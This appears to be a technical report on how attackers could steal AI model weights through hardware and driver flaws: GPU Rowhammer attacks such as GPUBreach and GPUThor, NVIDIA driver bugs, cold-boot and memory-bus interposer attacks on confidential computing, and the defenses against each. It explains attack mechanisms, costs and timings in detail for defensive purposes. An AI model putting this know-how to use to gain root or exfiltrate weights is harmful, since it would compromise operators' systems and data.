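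Quarkslab reported the bugs on June 18, 2025. On July 14, NVIDIA replied that it couldn't reproduce them. On August 8, it said it would release fixes by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to wait until then. Quarkslab refused, but later agreed to extend its deadline to October 23. NVIDIA published the fixes on October 9, 113 days after the report, and Quarkslab released its complete exploit five days later.

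Five days is a short time to update a training cluster, because replacing the driver means stopping every job on the GPU. The fix may also be incomplete, because NVIDIA seemed to use its new, safer way of storing the temporary record only in the function that Quarkslab had attacked. Quarkslab warned that other functions could have the same weakness if another bug causes an oops, but it did not test this.

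### NVIDIA's 2026 driver bulletin

NVIDIA continues to find and fix serious flaws in the driver. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes a 2026 bulletin listing 14 flaws in the Windows and Linux drivers and NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. NVIDIA rated most of them high severity.

The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10. It is a use-after-free bug, like Quarkslab's second, and can let an attacker run code, gain privileges or steal data. Another flaw allows improper access to GPU resources through the kernel driver on both operating systems. Two flaws in the Linux version of nvidia-uvm let users without special privileges disrupt the system, and two more are in the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines.

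TechRadar gives 590.48.01 as the fixed version for Linux. NVIDIA maintains several driver branches, so operators on an older one should look up the fixed version for that branch.

### How Rowhammer works on a GPU

Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness of memory chips, so they can work even if the software has no bugs. DRAM stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. Each time the chip opens a row to read or write it, the neighboring rows lose a little charge. If an attacker opens a row often enough before the chip refreshes its neighbors, some bits in the neighboring rows flip, even if the attacker never accesses those rows. GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds.

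Modern chips look for rows that open unusually often and refresh their neighbors early. But they can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows as well.

Researchers published five such attacks on NVIDIA GPUs between July 2025 and August 2026. All five start from an unprivileged program that can run CUDA code on the GPU. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many bits each attack flipped on the RTX A6000, a workstation card.

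| Attack | Flips per GB on the RTX A6000 | Error correction | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Damage to AI models on the same GPU |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | All CPU memory, then root |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Root |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | All GPU memory, then root |
| GPUThor | About 114,000 | Off for this count, on for a later test | On or off, depending on the type of error | All GPU memory, then root |

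Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in a discrete GPU's memory. They found eight flips across four memory banks, enough to reduce the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. The attack could corrupt another program's data but not read it.

GDDRHammer and GeForge, both published in spring 2026, attack GPU page tables. Flipping the right bit in a page table entry makes one of the attacker's addresses point somewhere else. If it points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and choose which memory to read or write. With the IOMMU off, this includes CPU memory. Schneier reported that Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, called the result "complete compromise of the machine". The attacker can then copy keys and cached weights from CPU memory without first becoming root.

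Before GPUThor, the RTX A6000 and the consumer RTX 3060 were the only GPUs known to be vulnerable, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*.

### Why GPUBreach gained root with the IOMMU on

GPUBreach also starts by corrupting GPU page tables. Lin and colleagues hammered six memory banks on an RTX A6000 and found 34 bit flips, nine of which they could use. Finding each usable flip took about three hours on average. Once they had one, they could take over the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds.

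With the IOMMU on, the attacker can't use the GPU to read all CPU memory. But the GPU still needs access to some buffers it shares with the driver. The GPU's management processor uses one of these buffers to send messages to the driver, and an attacker who controls the GPU page tables can also write to that buffer.

The driver didn't check that these messages were genuine. Each message includes the number of pieces to copy into a second buffer, which has room for 16. The driver didn't check this number either, so a value above 16 made it write past the end of the buffer and overwrite pointers that it used later. The attacker could then write four bytes at a time to any kernel address. Lin and colleagues used this to change their process's user ID to root, and they describe how to make the driver call kernel functions of the attacker's choice. The attack therefore gives kernel-level access,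 which defeats Yama, lockdown and SELinux.

The IOMMU worked as designed and restricted the GPU to permitted memory, but it can't check whether the data there is safe. The researchers read the driver's source code and found dozens of other places where it used values from the GPU without checking them.

This half of the attack doesn't depend on Rowhammer or on a particular GPU. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and with simulated bit flips on a laptop GPU and an L4 server GPU. Malicious GPU firmware could probably exploit the same flaws. An attacker also needs certain kernel addresses, which the researchers assumed an attacker could get through other known leaks.

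### Reading model weights from another process

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to copy the weights of a language model that another process was serving on the same GPU. They tried four families of models with about 7 billion parameters, roughly 16 GB each. A full copy took about 90 seconds.

They then compared statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, with those of known models. This identified the right family even for fine-tuned models. They didn't try to rebuild a working model from the copy, which would also require finding where each layer begins and how the software arranged it. An attacker who can study the same serving software on their own machine could work this out more easily.

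The copying speed works out to about 180 MB per second. At that rate, an attacker would need about 12 minutes to copy one GPU's 125 GB share of a 1 TB model. This estimate is only an illustration, since nobody has demonstrated the attack on the GPUs that serve models of that size.

Keys in GPU memory are also at risk. The researchers attacked an NVIDIA encryption library that kept a private key in GPU memory for less than a millisecond at a time, and recovered the key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Designs in which the GPU decrypts the weights should therefore keep the key out of ordinary GPU memory.

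Giving the model server its own GPU prevents this direct copying between processes, but an attacker who gains kernel-level access through another GPU on the same host can still reach the server's GPU through the driver. Untrusted GPU code should therefore run on a separate host.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair some memory errors. According to Lin and colleagues, the GPUs they tested use one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, the hardware can treat them as a single error, flip a fourth bit and continue running.

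The earlier attacks caused so few flips that two rarely fell within the same 16 bytes, so ECC stopped them. GPUThor causes far more flips by opening the rows next to its target much more often than it opens the decoy rows. Earlier attempts to do this on GPUs had largely failed because the hardware merges repeated requests for the same row, but GPUThor keeps the requests separate. The researchers also found that the chip's defense acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which allowed longer and more intense access patterns.

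| GPU | Flips per GB, ECC off | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | About 72,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | About 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | About 377,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | About 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

The last two columns count flips in four banks of each card. With ECC off, gaining root on the RTX A6000 took 1.1 minutes from start to finish, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's pattern.

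The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered four banks of the RTX A6000 for about a day each. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it corrected wrongly. Both types can lead to root:

- **Wrongly corrected error.** The GPU keeps running as if nothing had happened, so the attacker can continue with the GPUBreach method. This worked with the IOMMU on.
- **Detected error.** The driver stops every program on the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds. Until then, the attacker can still use the corrupted page table. That was enough time to gain root with the IOMMU off, but too little to apply the GPUBreach method directly with it on.

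Preparing the attack with ECC on took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. Only one error in the campaign was the type that worked with the IOMMU on, so ECC and the IOMMU together still make the attack much harder.

The GPUThor researchers showed that they could gain root with ECC enabled only on the RTX A6000, because they rented the other three GPU models from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly says they did this on all four.

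Attackers can also use GPUThor just to disrupt service. Each detected error stops all work on the card until someone resets it. The researchers estimate that a cloud server would lose 5.5 hours a day if errors occurred about once an hour and each took 20 minutes to recover from.

### No demonstrated attack on data-center memory

Every GPU on which these attacks flipped bits has GDDR6 memory. The GPUs that train and serve the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and no published attack appears to have flipped bits in HBM on a GPU. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e. GPUThor caused none on an A30 with HBM2 or on several server cards with GDDR6, including the A10, L4 and L40.

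These results are encouraging but don't show that HBM is safe. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these extra GPUs, and neither study covers the newer Hopper or Blackwell data-center models. A pattern that fails on one type of chip can also succeed after researchers work out how that chip's defense behaves, as GPUThor did for GDDR6. HBM chips aren't inherently immune. A 2023 study cited by GPUThor flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test board.

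If someone does find a working pattern, ECC may not be enough. Lin and colleagues note that the A100 uses the same class of ECC, so triple bit flips could still give an attacker root access on it. The A100 and later server GPUs can limit a detected error to the program that triggered it, which would reduce disruption to other users. HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chips, but this can also miss multi-bit errors.

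### NVIDIA's advice and the proposed defenses

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-center GPUs from Volta to Blackwell. The GPUBreach researchers still found two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with ECC off by default. On GDDR6 cards, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

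The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice on Rowhammer.

NVIDIA published new advice in August 2026, after GPUThor. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power for research, summarizes it as follows:

- Turn on ECC and the IOMMU together.
- Use data-center GPUs where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and rows that the GPU has replaced.
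- Review which users and workloads share a GPU.

The notice also warns that a driver update can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware. It claims that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root. "Limit" is more accurate, since GPUBreach and one version of GPUThor gained root with the IOMMU on.

The advice also conflicts with NVIDIA's IOMMU instructions for GPUDirect RDMA, so operators have another reason to test translated mode, especially on hosts that run untrusted GPU code.

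Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress, because hammering usually causes many errors that ECC corrects before causing one that the attacker can use. But the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the GPU doesn't replace a row after an error that it corrected wrongly. An alert should go off when the count starts rising quickly rather than when it reaches a high fixed total.

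Root can turn ECC off, but the change takes effect only after a reset. Operators should check that ECC is on before a host receives the weight key.

The researchers also propose changes that only NVIDIA or memory makers can carry out:

| Proposed defense | What it would prevent | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check every value that the GPU sends to the driver | The step from a compromised GPU to root with the IOMMU on | Doesn't protect GPU memory |
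| Keep GPU page tables away from ordinary data | Targeted flips in page tables | Other data could still flip |
| Restrict small memory pages | Precise placement of page tables | Access to memory shared with the CPU could be up to 256 times slower |
| Stronger ECC | More errors that involve several bits | Uses more memory and bandwidth |
| Count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbors in time | The bit flips themselves | Needs new hardware |

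Checking the GPU's messages looks like the best first step. NVIDIA can do it in software, and it would also help against malicious firmware on data-center GPUs, even if no one ever flips bits in their memory.

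## Full-memory encryption and physical attacks on DRAM

A physical attacker can take memory modules out of a server, or put a circuit board between a module and its socket. Full-memory encryption, in which the CPU's memory controller encrypts everything it writes to DRAM, defeats the simplest of these attacks but doesn't protect against an attacker with root access. Confidential virtual machines also prevent the host's kernel from reading their memory. Since 2024, however, researchers have broken several of them with equipment that cost between $10 and $1,000.

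### What a cold-boot attack recovers

In 2008, a group led by researchers at Princeton University showed that DRAM contents fade over seconds after the power goes off, although many engineers had assumed they vanished immediately because DRAM needs constant refreshing. At normal temperatures, the modules they tested took between 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose everything. When the researchers cooled modules to about −50 °C with an ordinary can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. An attacker therefore has time to move the modules to another machine, or to restart the same machine with a program that copies its memory.

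The researchers used this cold-boot attack to recover disk encryption keys from several common products, including Linux's dm-crypt. They could correct a few wrong bits by using the redundancy in AES's round keys.

Weights have no such repetition. If 1% of the bits are wrong, about 15% of 16-bit weights contain at least one error. Some of the corrupted weights would be far too large, but an attacker could find them and set them to zero, and the model might still work. A bigger obstacle is that servers spread consecutive addresses across all their memory modules. A thief would have to remove and cool perhaps 16 or 32 modules to get a complete model, whereas a 32-byte key is often stored entirely on one module.

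Newer memory controllers scramble data before sending it to DRAM, mainly for electrical reasons. Scrambling isn't encryption, and researchers at the University of Michigan showed in 2017 that they could undo it on DDR4, the generation before today's DDR5.

### How the memory controller encrypts a block

Intel (2025), in a technical paper on memory protection, describes an encryption engine directly in the path between the processor and its memory. Data stays in plaintext in the CPU's caches. When a 64-byte cache line leaves for DRAM, the engine encrypts it in four blocks of 16 bytes with AES-XTS, a standard method also common in disk encryption:

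C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E_K2(A) ⊗ α^j

P is the plaintext block and C is the ciphertext sent to the memory module. E_K1 and E_K2 are AES encryption under two different keys, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. T is the tweak. The engine computes it from the physical address A, then multiplies it by a fixed value once for each earlier block in the same unit (j times), so that neighboring blocks get different tweaks. The same data therefore encrypts to different ciphertext at every address. When the CPU reads the line back, the engine reverses the calculation.

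AMD also puts its encryption engines in the memory controllers. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, third-generation EPYC server processors (Milan) use AES-128 in XEX mode, on which XTS is based. Genoa and later processors use AES-256 in XTS mode.

The encryption keys stay inside the processor. Intel derives its main key from a random number fixed in each chip at the factory and a second value that normally changes at every boot. In a server with two processors, each has its own key. If a thief moves a memory module to another machine, its contents decrypt to noise, as does data left in memory after a restart with a new key. This closes a gap in verified boot, since an attacker who boots their own system can no longer search old memory for pieces of a model. Intel lets the firmware supply the second value instead of the chip, so operators should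 confirm that this value changes at every boot.

### TME, SME and their variants

Intel's basic feature is Total Memory Encryption (TME), and AMD's is Secure Memory Encryption (SME). Each has a variant that changes who decides what to encrypt.

| Feature | Keys | What it encrypts | How an operator turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TME (Intel) | One | All memory | In the firmware, which locks the setting early in boot |
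| Multi-key TME (Intel) | Several | Each page under the key that software selects, or not at all | In the firmware, then in the kernel or hypervisor |
| SME (AMD) | One | Pages that the kernel marks in its page tables | In the firmware, then with a kernel boot parameter |
| Transparent SME (AMD) | One | All memory | In the firmware |

TME and transparent SME are the simplest choices against a physical attacker because they don't rely on software to mark pages for encryption. Multi-key TME is mainly meant to support virtual machines. The kernel or hypervisor writes a key number into the upper bits of an address in the page tables, and the memory controller uses that number to look up the key. Mainline Linux uses the extra keys for confidential virtual machines, not for ordinary programs.

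On a GPU node, Linux's default IOMMU setting for plain SME also conflicts with the settings that many GPU vendors recommend. SME marks a page for encryption with a high address bit, and some devices can't send addresses that long. Linux therefore turns off IOMMU passthrough by default when SME is active, so that the IOMMU can translate addresses for those devices. Transparent SME avoids this problem because devices use normal addresses.

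Encryption adds a few nanoseconds to a DRAM read, which takes around 100 nanoseconds without it. As a rough estimate, programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory may slow down by a few percent and others by less. On a GPU node, the slowdown should mostly affect loading weights, writing checkpoints and preparing data. An operator can measure it by timing a model load with encryption on and off.

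Operators should also check the setting after firmware updates. Constantin (2026), in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM*, reported that AMD had silently disabled transparent SME on consumer Ryzen processors through a firmware update. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, AMD promised to restore it in July after complaints. The change affected desktop chips, but a server's firmware could also lose the setting without warning. Linux can report whether transparent SME is on.

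### Why root and devices still read plaintext

The memory controller decrypts data for any request that reaches it, whichever program sent it. Root therefore gets plaintext when it reads a serving process's memory through ptrace or /proc/kcore. eBPF programs and crash dumps also work as they do without encryption.

Requests from devices also pass through the memory controller, so a network card or GPU that reads CPU memory by DMA receives decrypted data, which it needs to function. An attacker who can plug a malicious PCIe card into a running server can also read plaintext this way, unless the IOMMU blocks the card.

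Full-memory encryption therefore protects only data that an attacker takes from the memory modules or the wires leading to them. It's still worth turning on, since it adds little overhead and makes the data on stolen or discarded modules unreadable, but it doesn't replace protections against software attackers.

### What the encryption leaves out

Someone who taps the memory bus can learn about the data without the key. The address-dependent tweak stays the same until the key changes, so until then, writing the same 16 bytes to the same address produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a block returns to an earlier value. If only a few values are possible, they can record the ciphertext for each one and use it to identify the value later.

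Memory encryption usually leaves the addresses sent to DRAM unencrypted. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack that infers secrets from the pattern of a program's memory accesses, which these addresses reveal.

Basic memory encryption also lacks integrity protection, so the processor can't detect altered ciphertext, and freshness protection, so it can't tell whether it is reading the latest version. An attacker can put an old block back at the same address, and the processor will accept it as current.

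*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) compares the designs that rely on this encryption. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect whole virtual machines.

| Design | Hides data | Detects altered data | Detects old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX, for servers | Yes | No | No |
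| TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

The original SGX had all three properties because it used a different tweak for each write, but tracking those tweaks takes memory and time. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original SGX could protect at most 512 MB, while Intel wanted the server version to cover 1 TB. A model that needs hundreds of gigabytes would not have fit in the older design.

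### BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Four attacks published between December 2024 and October 2025 showed how cheaply someone could exploit these gaps.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Physical access | Software access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Once, to a memory module | Control of the host | Faked SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | An interposer on a module | Control of the host | Plaintext from SGX; broken SEV-SNP protection |
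| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An interposer on a module | Control of the host | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An interposer on a module | A modified kernel | Attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

Battering RAM and WireTap became public within days of each other in the fall of 2025, and TEE.fail followed a few weeks later.

BadRAM alters the small chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor, so that it reports a larger size. The processor then uses addresses beyond the module's real capacity, which the module treats as aliases for real addresses. The processor protects a confidential page's normal address but not its alias, so the host can use the alias to save the page's ciphertext and write it back later. If the module's maker hasn't locked the chip, the attacker might not need physical access. AMD's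 *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists kernel-level access to such a system as one way to exploit the flaw.

AMD and Intel processors now check for aliases at boot. The Battering RAM attack uses an interposer, a circuit board between the memory module and its socket, which behaves normally during startup and creates aliases later. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that this evades a check made only at boot. All SGX enclaves on a server share one encryption key, so if an attacker's enclave later gets the same physical address as a victim's, the victim's old ciphertext decrypts correctly for the attacker.

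**WireTap** is a passive interposer, which means it records traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers built it from second-hand electronics and extracted the key SGX uses to prove to outsiders that it is genuine.

TEE.fail, by the same research group, extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the price of recording memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues recorded it with an outdated logic analyzer, tweezers and a soldering iron. Their equipment could monitor only one of a server's memory channels, so they modified the kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

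TEE.fail needs only a small dictionary of ciphertexts. When the processor signs an attestation report, its software builds a table of precomputed numbers and uses a few bits of the secret key at a time to pick an entry. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the software fills the table, then watches which entries the software reads. If each step used 4 bits, the table would have 16 entries, and observing 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit key. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's key by observing only one signature.

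With that key, they could sign reports for a machine with no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, then ran GPU workloads outside any protected environment.

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker already controls the host's software. On a normal serving host, someone with that much control can read the weights without an interposer. The attacks therefore matter most when an operator uses confidential virtual machines to keep weights from the people who run the servers, as when a laboratory rents GPUs from a cloud provider.

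### What Intel and AMD did

AMD rated BadRAM as medium severity and released firmware that checks for aliases at boot, but it declined to fix the later attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both place physical attacks outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and names fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel had already told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption engine, so existing processors will stay vulnerable. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to multi-key TME as additional protection.

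That protection depends on an optional integrity mode, which Intel offers on some recent Xeon processors. The memory controller computes a 28-bit code from each cache line's ciphertext, its tweak and a secret key, and checks the code when it reads the line back. A random change would pass this check about once in 268 million attempts. The tweak comes from the address and the encryption key, so the check also detects ciphertext an attacker has moved from another address or from a virtual machine with a different key.

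Intel stores the codes in memory normally reserved for error correction. The mode uses no additional bandwidth as a result, but the server can correct fewer memory errors. This is a drawback in a large training cluster, where hardware failures already interrupt work many times a day.

Integrity mode also doesn't stop a passive interposer such as TEE.fail's, because it only detects changes to memory. Nor does it record which version of a block is newest, so an old block with its old authentication code still passes the check at the same address.

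### DDRop and missing writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses the missing freshness check. An interposer introduces errors into selected write commands and blocks the signal the memory module would use to report them. The module discards the commands, and the processor later reads the old contents as if they were new. The parts cost $159, and installation takes minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through the host's software, which they must already control.

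The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to change memory traffic on DDR5. DDR5's new command format had blocked the aliasing that Battering RAM used on DDR4.

On Intel TDX, the researchers prevented trusted firmware from clearing a new page table. The old data in it then worked as page-table entries of their choice, which gave their own virtual machine access to any physical address. They used this in two ways:

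- **Debug mode.** They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The host could then copy all its memory in plaintext and put the original settings back, so that the victim noticed nothing. This works only in TDX's default mode, not in integrity mode.
- **Forged attestation.** They replaced the recorded measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. It then passed attestation even though it could run any software. This works in both modes.

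Integrity mode is worth using where the hardware supports it, because it blocks the attack that exposes a victim's memory directly. But an attacker can also get the weights with a forged attestation report, if a key server accepts the report and sends the decryption key to the attacker's machine.

### Could an attacker read weights from the ciphertext?

None of these attacks included an attempt to decrypt a large model block by block, so the following numbers are estimates, not published results. By these estimates, a dictionary like TEE.fail's would probably be useless against most weights.

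A 128-bit block holds eight 16-bit weights or thirty-two 4-bit weights, and has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values. Real weights vary less than that. Lossless compression shrinks weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, by about 30%, which suggests that each carries around 11 bits of information. A block of eight would then have about 2^88 (3 × 10^26) likely combinations. Smaller weights don't help the attacker, because a block contains more of them. If each 4-bit weight carries 3.5 bits of information, a block has about 2^112 likely combinations.

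The attacker also needs a separate dictionary for every address, since each has its own tweak. Suppose they could write known data to one address and record the ciphertext 10 million times per second, which is generous. In a year they would collect:

10^7 per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^14 entries

That covers about one in a trillion of the likely values for eight 16-bit weights. Storing the entries would take about 10 petabytes. A 1 TB model has 62.5 billion blocks.

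| What the attacker wants to recognize | Likely values | Share covered by a one-year dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit step of a signature | 16 | All |
| Eight 16-bit weights | 3 × 10^26 | About 1 in 10^12 |
| Thirty-two 4-bit weights | 5 × 10^33 | About 1 in 10^19 |

An observer can easily recognize a block of zeros, and so could locate the zeros in a model with many weights set to zero. The observer could also see which blocks change between two updates, or confirm a guess that a host is running a particular public model, but all of this falls far short of having the weights.

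The estimate covers only attempts to match stored weights to known values. An attacker may learn more by watching a model compute. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights despite memory encryption by using ciphertext side channels, which are patterns in how encrypted data changes. Such an attack needs the model's intermediate results to pass through encrypted CPU memory. On a GPU node, most of them stay on the GPU, so the attack is more relevant to models that run wholly or partly on CPUs.

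Keys are a better target, but an attacker can't read them directly with a dictionary either, because a random 256-bit key fills two blocks, each with 2^128 possible values. TEE.fail succeeded because the signing software used small pieces of the key to select table entries. Modern processors have AES instructions that don't use such tables, so the key that decrypts the weight file is less exposed to this attack than the key that signs attestation reports. But a stolen signing key can be enough to obtain the weight key from a server that checks attestation, and the attacker could then decrypt the whole file on their own machine.

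Replaying old ciphertext also avoids the dictionary problem, because the processor decrypts the block for the attacker, who doesn't need to know what it contains. Battering RAM used this against SGX enclaves, which share a key. In principle, ordinary full-memory encryption has the same weakness, since every process on the host shares one key. An insider with an interposer and an ordinary account might be able to recover data that the model server had stored at an address their own program now uses. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, and recovering a whole model this way would be slow. A successful DDRop attack on a virtual machine in debug mode would be far worse, because the host could then copy decrypted weights as fast as software can read them.

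### Memory on the GPU

GPU memory doesn't go through the CPU's encryption engine, so TME and SME don't protect the weights there. Hopper was NVIDIA's first GPU generation with a confidential mode. This mode encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU and blocks the host from reading protected GPU memory, but it leaves data in the GPU's HBM unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts traffic between GPUs, but HBM apparently remains in plaintext. NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack for Rubin, the generation after that. Operators who need encrypted HBM should ask whether this protection includes HBM encryption.

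NVIDIA relies instead on how hard HBM is to reach. The memory stacks are in the same package as the GPU, connected by thousands of microscopic wires, so there is no socket for an interposer and no module to pull out and cool. An attacker would have to open the package and probe it without breaking it, which would take a well-equipped laboratory and probably destroy some GPUs. De Meulemeester and colleagues list highly integrated memory as one of two thorough defenses against attacks like BadRAM, the other being stronger encryption, but note that integration limits the memory's size and flexibility.

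Workstation GPUs with GDDR memory have their memory chips soldered to the board around the processor. The connections are easier to reach than those of HBM, but harder to reach than those in a socket. A server's main memory remains the weakest point, because its copies of the weights are normally on removable modules. NVIDIA's Grace CPU is an exception because it uses soldered memory, but its successor, Vera, returns to removable modules.

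### Confidential virtual machines

Memory encryption alone doesn't stop a host's kernel from reading data, because the memory controller would decrypt it for the kernel. Confidential virtual machines add restrictions on which software can access memory. Wilke (2025), a doctoral thesis by one of BadRAM's discoverers, describes these restrictions as the defense against software outside the protected environment, and encryption as the defense against physical attacks.

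On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own encryption key. The hardware also enforces a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the host's kernel can't write to a protected virtual machine's pages. With Intel TDX, only trusted firmware can use the keys of protected virtual machines, and if the host tries to read their memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern. An attacker with root or kernel-level access on the host therefore can't use ptrace, /proc/kcore or a malicious module to read weights in a protected virtual machine.

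On a GPU node, this protection must extend to the GPU. Without hardware support, the virtual machine encrypts data itself and passes it through an ordinary shared buffer, which slows loading. Intel's faster method, TDX Connect, encrypts the link and lets an approved GPU read protected memory directly. It is available on Xeon 6 processors, and NVIDIA planned to support this kind of connection on Blackwell.

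The virtual machine still needs protection from software running inside it. Its own kernel and root user can read everything in its memory, and a flaw in the serving software can still expose the weights. Operators therefore need the same limits on debugging, modules and tracing inside the virtual machine as on any other host. The host can also stop the virtual machine at any time.

Research has shown that a malicious host can infer data from a protected virtual machine's memory accesses. In response, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends that programmers avoid accesses that depend on secrets. A running language model reads the same weights in nearly the same order whatever their values, so this kind of leak is more likely to reveal users' text than the weights.

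Flaws in the protection itself are more serious, since some of them don't require any physical access:

- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that redirects the startup traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The checks pass, but the memory protections are never set up. A malicious host can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.
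- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers first ran their own code on the security processor, then read the secret from the chip's fuses, entirely through software.
- Google found a flaw in TDX 1.5 that let the host take over a protected virtual machine completely, and four more that leaked memory from Intel's trusted firmware. It worked with Intel on the review.

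A laboratory that owns its servers has some advantages here. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an interposer has to be installed on the machine, so guarded data centers are harder to attack. Staff still have access, and KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, names maintenance workers as possible attackers. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery, which data center guards won't notice. Inspecting memory sockets when servers arrive and after each repair would address both risks.

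Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting attestation only from specific processors in known locations. This is easier for a laboratory than for a public network, because a laboratory can list every processor it has bought. A thief would then gain nothing by extracting a key from their own server, and would have to attack one of the listed machines.
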